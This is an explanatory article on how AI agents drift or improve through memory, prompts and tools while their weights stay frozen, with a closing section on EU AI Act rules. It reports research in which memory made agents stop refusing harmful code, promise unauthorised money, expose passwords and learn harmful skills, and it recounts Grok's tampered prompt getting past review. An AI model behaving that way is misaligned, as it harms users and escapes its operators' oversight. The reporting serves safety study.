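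The tasks were repeated, so the third version had already been told the answer to each task it had failed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can store a correction and use it later, but not that it can handle a new problem. But the averages include each task's first attempt, when the memory was still empty, so they understate how much the notes helped afterwards. All three researchers work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system they tested, though they released their data and test program.

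They also had each model read the other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points with Claude's notes, and Claude's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's. A company could therefore replace its model and keep much of what the old agent had learned, as operators can move a database's disk from an old server to a new one. But Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model did worse with another's notes than with none.

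### A fixed model that can simulate any computer

Two theoretical results help explain how much can change around fixed weights. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) examines what a frozen model could compute if it could also read and write an external memory.

A model can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it can receive only a finite number of different inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can't do some simple jobs, like checking whether the brackets match in a text when there is no limit on the text's length.

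A Turing machine can keep adapting with a fixed table of rules because it has an unlimited tape to write on. At each step it reads one cell of the tape, and the rules determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other computer if the tape contains the right program. Schuurmans chose one with 15 states and two symbols. If it reads a 0 in state A, for example, it writes a 0, moves right and enters state B.

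To simulate the machine, Schuurmans stored one prompt for each state in an external memory, along with the contents of the tape. Each step has three parts:

1. The harness fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol in the current cell.
2. The model outputs a short line giving the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. A simple pattern-matching program makes these changes in the memory.

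Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran all 29 on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, set to give its most likely output every time, and every answer was right. No other case can arise, so a computation of any length will also be right.

The proof requires unlimited memory, which no real system has. Finding suitable prompts also took a lot of work. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". A later paper, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), objects that the result depends on pattern-matching programs outside the model, and argues that a model doesn't need external memory to be universal.

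A more basic limit is that a 29-line table could replace the language model, because the model only looks up the next step while the memory and the loop supply the computing power. Somebody also has to write the program on the tape. The result rules out the argument that frozen weights put a fixed ceiling on what a system with memory can compute, but it gives no reason to expect that the shop's agent will work out how to handle voucher returns.

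### Context as an implicit change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studied what context does inside a model. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, an attention layer first combines information from the context with the token the model is processing. The next layer multiplies the resulting list of numbers by a matrix of weights, *W*.

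Let *a* be that list when the model reads the token alone, and *a′* the list when it also reads some context. With the context, the next layer calculates *Wa′*. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change to the weights, Δ*W*, that would give the same result without the context, so that (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *Wa′*. The smallest such change is

Δ*W* = *W*(*a′* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

where *a*ᵀ is the list *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula works because *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖². Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* therefore gives *W*(*a′* − *a*), and adding this to *Wa* gives *Wa′*.

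For example, suppose *W* doubles the first number in a list and leaves the second alone. The list is (1, 0) without context and (1, 1) with it, so the layer should output (2, 1). The formula changes one entry of *W* so that it also adds the first input number to the second output. The changed weights then turn (1, 0) into (2, 1).

Now suppose the model processes another token, whose list is (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The right output is again (2, 1), but the changed weights give (0, 1), so this token needs a different change. Because the change needed depends on the token, in general no single change to the weights can exactly replace a piece of context.

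Dherin and colleagues tested a fuller version of the formula on a ten-layer transformer they had trained to fit lines to data. The model's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the calculated weight changes to about one part in a million. For a single-layer model, they also combined the changes for up to 100 inputs into one fixed edit, which nearly reproduced the context's effect on new inputs. Both models are tiny compared with the ones behind chatbots.

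The computer never calculates Δ*W*. The weights stay the same, and the equivalent change disappears when the text leaves the context. Dherin and colleagues also describe the sequence of changes as a kind of gradient descent, the standard method of training, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written in that form. The result still shows that, for one token at a time, reading text can have exactly the same effect as editing weights. To make that effect last, a system has to save the text and supply it again.

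### How much agents gained from notes

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave models a short document of useful methods and had them revise it as they worked through a series of problems. Nobody told the models whether their answers were right. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10 per cent of 100 puzzles with an ordinary prompt and 99 per cent with the cheatsheet. Early in the series, it wrote a Python program that tried every combination, then saved and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12 to 14 per cent.

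A second baseline separates the effect of the notes from the effect of the instructions that came with them. On 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude answered 7 correctly with the ordinary prompt, 11 with the cheatsheet's instructions but an empty cheatsheet, and 15 with the notes, so about half of the improvement came from the instructions. GPT-4o scored slightly lower with the cheatsheet than without it on a set of engineering questions.

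A model that repeatedly rewrites all of its notes may discard most of them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet. At one step the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent had reached without notes.

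The paper's own method, ACE, stores notes as separate numbered entries. One copy of the model attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes entries, which an ordinary program adds to the list. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 per cent when the agent could learn from correct answers, and to 57.2 per cent when it learned only from what happened when its code ran. Without reliable feedback, the notes could do harm. On a task labelling financial documents, accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent when ACE updated its notes during the test without seeing the right answers.

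ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures. After each task the model judges whether it succeeded, then writes short entries about what worked or what to avoid. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7 to 53.9 per cent. In a test on shopping sites with a smaller Gemini model, lessons from successes alone gave a success rate of 46.5 per cent, and adding lessons from failures raised it to 49.7 per cent. The model judged its own work correctly only 72.7 per cent of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues found that varying this accuracy between 70 and 90 per cent in simulation made little difference.

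### An agent that rewrites its own tools

The harness can change too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program while the model inside it stays frozen. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it performs poorly, because a later improvement may build on it.

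The best agent could view and replace parts of a file instead of whole files, and it made several attempts at a task and chose the best one. It scored 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, while the original agent scored 20 per cent. Two simpler versions of the system, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, did worse.

Picking the best of many agents by their scores on the same tasks tends to exaggerate the improvement. A better test is Polyglot, a separate set of programming exercises not used in this selection, where the agent scored 28.9 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for the original. The new tools also raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during its search, from 19 to 59.5 per cent. In server terms, this is more like releasing a new program every round and keeping the old ones for rollback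 than like changing a database.

A single run took about two weeks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Results from 2026

More recent studies agree that state stored outside a model can help, but they disagree about how reliably it does. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models. Every model scored higher with any form of memory than with none, but no memory system was best for every model. Adding a separate memory system to the one already built into the harness lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

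*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) reports less encouraging results. On most of its tasks, which span six fields, giving the model its recent history worked better than a purpose-built memory system. Even the best system gained only 25.4 per cent, on the benchmark's normalised scale, over the same system without memory. In Dynamic Cheatsheet's tests on AIME questions, pasting in the whole history had worked much worse than keeping selected notes. The results may differ because newer models cope better with long inputs, or because of the kind of task, since an agent exploring the same database again can reuse more of its history than one answering unrelated mathematics questions.

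*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that kept adding lessons without merging them improved at first but, as the lessons accumulated, did worse than an agent with no memory. The paper's system compares several attempts at the same task, merges overlapping lessons and records when each one applies. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes keeping only the records of what happened. The agent derives rules from them for the next task and then discards the rules, so a mistaken rule can't become the basis for further rules. On three benchmarks, this gave a higher overall success rate at a lower cost.

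Other researchers have automated the writing of instructions. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), one agent improves the written skills that another uses to build its context. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Tablan and colleagues describe several similar projects that treat a skill document as the trainable part of a frozen agent.

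### Where text falls short

A database can keep growing without changing how a program handles one order, but an agent's notes have to fit into its context along with the task. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites research in which models that could accept 128,000 tokens used only about 20,000 effectively. The 86,000-token contexts suggest that this limit varies with the model and the task. Long notes also cost money every time a model reads them, although a provider can store the processed form of text that doesn't change. In one test, this cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6 per cent.

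If the notes don't all fit, the harness has to select some, and it may select badly. GPT-4o's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 57.1 to 55.1 per cent when Suzgun and colleagues gave it the most similar earlier questions and answers from the set. Weaker models also write poor notes and then have to rely on them. GPT-4o mini scored 16.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME questions with an ordinary prompt, but 13.3 per cent with notes selected for each question.

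A correct note can mislead if it is too broad. Suppose the shop's agent had written "always issue a voucher before creating a return label". It might then give vouchers to customers who had paid by card. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons agents wrote for themselves helped with similar tasks but harmed performance on others. Broad lessons did considerably more harm than specific ones, and narrowing fixed many of the harmful lessons that were also useful.

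*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo* objects that an agent with notes hasn't learned anything and only has a memo to reread. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) similarly argues that such an agent can consult its experience but can't build it into the computation behind its decisions. This is true, but it matters only if rereading works less well than training. For some skills, rereading works well. GPT-4o's saved program solved nearly every puzzle, and the "memo" paper itself accepts that rules and programs in the context can generalise perfectly. Habits, such as knowing when to stop and check one's work, are harder to write down.

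### Context compared with training

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two directly. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments, in five different orders. The model made 16 attempts at each task before it could learn from that task, and only those attempts counted towards its score, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

One version of the agent kept successful past attempts in its context until the space ran out. Another used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights to make attempts more likely if they score above the group's average. A third did both.

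| Environment | Neither | Past attempts in context | Weight training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a code library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Using simulated apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

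Context helped more than training overall, and by a wide margin in three environments. The two were about equal in the fourth, which had 44 tasks, about twice as many as each of the others, so training may need more experience to catch up. Both methods together averaged only 2.2 points higher than context alone, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.0 points, so that difference alone is weak evidence that the combination is better. But adding GRPO raised the average under all four rules the researchers tried for choosing which attempts to keep. Another training method, in which the model imitates a better-informed copy of itself, slightly lowered the average when used alone.

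With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up things it had already seen, such as how an app worked, but it also skipped checks that each new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a query without running one first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO, the agent still saved time on familiar material but went back to testing its queries. This supports the idea that text conveys facts about an environment better than it conveys careful habits, at least for a model of this size.

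Mirtaheri and colleagues review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In one, improving the prompt worked better than reinforcement learning on the same training data. In another, models generalised more flexibly from examples in their context than from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular set of examples. In a third, whether the harness or the weights limited an agent depended on the field. But when people deliberately made instructions hard to follow, updating the weights worked better than learning from context.

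## Has AI behaviour drifted while the weights stayed the same?

Some AI products have suddenly started behaving differently because somebody edited a prompt or the software around a model. Agents have also changed gradually while building up notes, tools and procedures, the same kinds of state that helped them improve in other experiments. Most of the evidence about sudden changes comes from companies describing their own failures. Controlled experiments have found gradual drift, though they usually give the agents short, invented histories.

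### Grok's altered instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one case in which someone had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. Grok stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

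xAI took more than a day to explain. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company reversed the change and promised new checks on employees' edits. This was much like the hand edits that immutable servers were meant to prevent.

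The second incident began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that ran before the bot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The news station KEYT lists the instructions that xAI blamed, including one that described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people and another that asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was active for 16 hours. xAI froze the bot's account on the evening of 8 July, removed the old code and published a new prompt.

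*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) quotes an xAI statement calling the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That may fairly describe what xAI changed, but the weights still mattered. Neither instruction mentions Hitler, and another model might have followed both by being a bit rude. As in Google's outage of June 2025, the failure depended on both the change and the part that stayed the same.

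Outsiders could do little to check xAI's account. The company published Grok's prompts, but the software developer Simon Willison noticed that the sentence about political correctness was missing from the published history. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, American lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had introduced. They also asked about an update to Grok on 4 July, three days before the change to the code. If that update included new weights, some of the new behaviour may have come from them. The speed of the change in behaviour doesn't show whether new weights contributed, because a company can switch models about as quickly as it can edit a prompt.

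A related problem soon appeared in a newer model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a popular meme about "MechaHitler". xAI responded by adjusting the prompts. In this case the state outside the model was the web, where a later model could read Grok's earlier posts.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a setting, a bug in the surrounding software and a line in the system prompt.

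| Change | Kind of state | In effect | How Anthropic found the problem | How Anthropic reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Setting | 4 March to 7 April | Users' complaints | Raised the default again |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Surrounding software | 26 March to 10 April | More than a week of investigation | Released a corrected version |
| Limits on the length of replies | System prompt | 16 to 20 April | Tests that removed lines from the prompt | Removed the instruction |

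Reasoning effort determines how long a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default because long pauses made the program look frozen, and in its tests the lower setting gave only slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, even with longer waits.

The second change was meant to make it cheaper and quicker to resume a session after an idle hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic's engineers to reproduce.

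The new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of testing. In one of a broader set of tests run later, the instruction lowered scores by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that the prompt caused the drop, because the test compared each model with and without the instruction. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction, so the weights and the prompt changed together for customers who upgraded that day.

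InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users reported such different symptoms because each change affected different users at different times. At first Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic says the changes did not affect requests sent directly to its models through the API, the interface for outside programs. A customer could therefore have tested Anthropic's explanation by giving the same tasks to a model through the API and through Claude Code.

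LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving users without an explanation for seven weeks. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less capable. Facebook already had similar safeguards for its settings in 2015.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

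*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they build up notes, tools and procedures. One agent, running on the coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through the software faults in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. It then received requests for harmful code. Adding the strategies to its context lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

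The effect is surprisingly large, given that the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. But Shao and colleagues compared the agent only with one that had no strategies, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the content of the strategies and how much from adding a lot of text about coding to a harmful request.

They also wrote 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In one medical case, the agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe with these records, and none were without them. Since the researchers wrote the records themselves, the result shows how strongly a misleading memory can influence a model, but not how often agents would form such memories on their own.

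In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. A memory that grows slowly can therefore still cause a sudden change in behaviour.

To study tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, which could pose a security risk. Averaged over eight models, agents handled 65.5 per cent of the second tasks unsafely. In about half of these cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These figures don't include agents that did the second task from scratch, so we can't tell from them whether reusing a tool made agents less safe.

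A workflow is the series of steps in which a system calls its model. Shao and colleagues had a program revise a workflow over 20 rounds to get better results on programming exercises, with Qwen2.5-72B as the model throughout. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request might also be the most dangerous.

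Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4 per cent.

### Separating memory from the passage of time

In real use, an agent may make more mistakes over time simply because its work gets harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,867 emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations such as leaking private information increased for email agents both with and without memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse.

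To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of an agent's memory after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions with each copy. They also asked each question without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. Violations on 12 of the 40 questions would give a rate of 30 per cent. Comparing the two answers also guards against a hidden change of model, because new weights would affect both.

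They tested eight memory designs on Enron's emails and in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. The rate generally rose as memory grew, reaching 30 to 50 per cent for several designs in the simulated offices. With a design that kept only recent material, the rate stayed flat, often at 10 to 20 per cent. Shuffling the interactions didn't remove the trend, so the amount stored mattered more than the order.

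In one case, one email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promised a colleague £25,000. The agent's memory combined the two into a general range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

These rates are much higher than a real office should expect, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation with at least one memory design. A random sample of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

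Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested three Claude models and GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two programs that give an agent access to a user's files and commands. They checked whether the agent exposed a password when it followed a note it had written earlier. They kept that note and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes. Exposure became more common as the unrelated notes grew in all seven combinations of model and program they tested. For GPT-5.4, it reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on SecLaw. If harmless, unrelated text can make an agent less careful, it may also account for some of the lost refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

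The content of an agent's memory also matters. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares biased preferences in memory with neutral memories, to control for the presence of extra text, and reports that the biased ones made tool use worse in every model it tested.

### Harmful procedures saved as skills

Many agents can save a procedure as a "skill", a file of instructions for use on later tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reset everything except the skills between tasks, so any change in behaviour had to come from the skills. They tested four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. In each of 25 sequences, an agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session.

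The researchers tried 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. All 21 produced unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm during the final harmless tasks. Agents without learned skills caused almost no harm in those tasks. Learned skills also helped agents complete more of the earlier harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a company that measured only usefulness could easily have missed the danger.

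When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' finding that an agent refused less often after ordinary coding tasks, but they tested their agent with harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues' final tasks were harmless. Ordinary experience may make an agent more willing to help with a harmful request without leading it to cause harm when nobody asks for it. Outsiders can also plant misleading content in an agent's memory.

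One filter removed unsafe steps from new skills and also retired any skills linked to harm. In OpenClaw's new sessions, it reduced harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A version that took more care to preserve useful steps kept completion at 52.0 per cent, with harm at 5.3 per cent.

Memory can also make an agent safer. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites EchoSafe, a system that uses stored reflections to adapt its safety decisions to the situation. The survey doesn't claim that text memories always improve safety.

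### Does the work itself get worse?

Tablan and colleagues found that notes can raise an agent's success rate, but the gain may not last. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model rewrote its notes after each puzzle, with the correct solution available. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6 per cent of the same puzzles. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote notes from all the solutions in one pass.

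Selection could explain some of this drop, since a model that has solved a puzzle once may fail the next time anyway. A repetition with 33 puzzles and ten runs gives a better estimate. The average success rate was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one round of updates and 38.5 per cent after ten.

In another test, coding agents had full control over their memories, including the ability to revise and delete entries.

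| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point. The table somewhat exaggerates the declines, because the best of several scores is partly luck. Agents that could keep the original records of their attempts did about twice as well as agents that had to summarise everything.

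*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions and scored the answers by fixed rules. One system stored every conversation in full, yet its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points. Its searches increasingly returned similar facts about other people or projects. The drop was the same with GPT-4o mini and the much newer gpt-6-luna, because a better model can't use a passage that the search doesn't find.

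Newer models did much better when they managed their own notes. By the last session, 76 per cent of the facts were missing from GPT-4o mini's notes, compared with only 1 per cent from Claude Haiku 5.5's. Similar entries lowered Haiku's accuracy by just 3 points. Zhu and colleagues think their direct questions probably overstate how reliable agents would be at tasks that depend on the same facts. Even so, the result suggests that serious decline is avoidable, at least over 50 sessions.

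*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) also found that when an outdated note contradicted a reliable tool, a model with 0.6 billion weights lost 18 points of accuracy, while models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights lost almost none.

An agent with memory can also fail for reasons unrelated to its notes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines 355 failures with memory on tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. An AI judge traced 52 per cent of them to a note the agent had followed, most often because the note was wrong. It found no link to memory in the other 171 cases, some of which may be ordinary variation between attempts.

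### Restoring the original behaviour

If the weights are frozen and operators restore all the other state, the agent's original behaviour must return, because the model's output probabilities depend only on its weights and context. Comparing an agent's behaviour with and without its stored memory therefore also tests the effect of clearing that memory. Shao and colleagues found no unsafe responses without the records they had written, which also showed that deleting those records would stop the unsafe responses.

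Restoring only some of the state may not be enough. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive and let it save notes from conversations that rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the cautious description but kept the notes. Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers to five difficult business decisions showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 originally, 7.0 with the new description and notes, and 5.4 after the description was back to normal. The share of the change that remained was

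(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

In a second experiment, with ten tasks and two other models, answers also stayed different after Tallam restored the description. But the notes this time were 50 short questions and answers about software, unrelated to the tasks. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at the start and 575 after the restoration, so the model may just have imitated the notes' brief style. Tallam calls both experiments preliminary.

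Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent has learned to give refunds too freely. If the staff correct its system prompt but leave its memory files alone, the habit may continue. Deleting the files would end it, but would also delete the useful note about vouchers. The staff could instead restore a copy of the memory from before the trouble began, if they can work out when that was. Checking the agent's past updates may not tell them, because the standard for accepting updates can change over time, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* warns. Resetting the memory also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, as *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) emphasises. The shop would still have to decide whether to ask its customers for the money back.

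## Do existing rules on changing AI systems cover external state?

Some existing rules can cover external state. The EU's AI Act regulates changes to a whole AI system, which may include its prompts, memory and retrieval library as well as its weights. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to a medical device's software. US state laws on the largest AI models mostly cover the model itself.

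Suppose a manufacturer sells hospitals an assistant that reads a patient's record and recommends treatment. Its weights never change, but the manufacturer updates the assistant's library of medical guidelines every week. The assistant also writes notes on past cases and reads them when similar patients arrive. Assume that it counts as a medical device in both the EU and the US, and that EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. It is then "high-risk" under the AI Act.

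### The EU's test for a substantial modification

A high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change made after release that the provider (here, the manufacturer) didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

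The definition doesn't mention weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives an example of a change without retraining. A retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's configuration screen to change how much each criterion counts and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The risks to applicants may change even though the code and the training data are the same. It is unclear whether this is a substantial modification.

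CERRE also lists types of change that could alter a system's risks, including retraining, connecting additional data sources, adding external tools, and revising a system prompt in a way that unlocks new capabilities. The list is a suggestion for future guidelines and has no legal force. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, were among the companies that gave the series support or input. The paper argues for leaving routine updates alone, so its inclusion of prompts and data sources is more persuasive than it would be from a campaigner for stricter rules.

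The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE still described them as forthcoming. The Commission's May draft guidelines deal only with which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

For the hospital assistant, the rules most clearly cover a change of purpose. If the original assessment covered only treatment advice, and a hospital rewrites the prompt so that the assistant also decides who gets an intensive care bed, the intended purpose has changed. That is a substantial modification, even though the hospital edited only a paragraph of text. CERRE points out that whoever makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system, so the hospital would take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

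### The weekly library update

If the manufacturer described the weekly updates in the initial assessment, an update that fits the description is not a substantial modification, even if it changes what the assistant recommends, because the definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. CERRE notes that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

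The text is less helpful if the manufacturer didn't plan the updates. It isn't clear that a new document changes the system. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. A retrieved guideline fits that definition, but so does a patient's blood test, which nobody would call a modification of the system. However, the manufacturer selects the guidelines and supplies them with the product, so the library also resembles a component. CERRE's list includes connecting a new data source but doesn't address new content in an existing one.

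The most workable approach is probably to judge a change by its effect. Under the Commission's *Article 15*, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its accuracy. Suppose the manufacturer declared that the assistant recommends the right treatment in 95 per cent of test cases, and an unplanned update to the guidelines on children's doses lowers this to 88 per cent. The update has changed the accuracy that the Act requires the manufacturer to declare, and it would be odd to ignore that because the weights are the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same guidelines would not matter. For changes between these extremes, the manufacturer has to use its judgement.

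A change in another company's product can also alter the assistant's behaviour. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, using a more sensitive alarm for those the first system rated as high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system on more recent patients, following a plan it declared in advance. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and probably isn't a substantial modification. But the monitoring system now receives ratings unlike those its vendor tested it with, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. In the notation used for the checkout service, only *R*, the replies from other services, has changed. The Act doesn't settle which company should reassess the combination.

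### Notes as a form of learning

The EU AI Act has a special rule for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

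By that description, the hospital assistant learns, because a note it wrote on Monday may change how it treats Friday's patient. A lawyer could object that the recital refers to changes in "the algorithm", which the notes don't change. But the article itself refers to changes to the system and its performance, which is broad enough to include notes.

It is harder to say how a manufacturer could determine the notes in advance, since it can't know in 2028 what the assistant will write in 2030. It could specify the kinds and number of notes the assistant may keep and the tests the assistant must still pass, but the Act doesn't state whether such limits are enough. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells calls the scope of the rule unclear and expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that don't substantially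 alter what a device does or what it is for.

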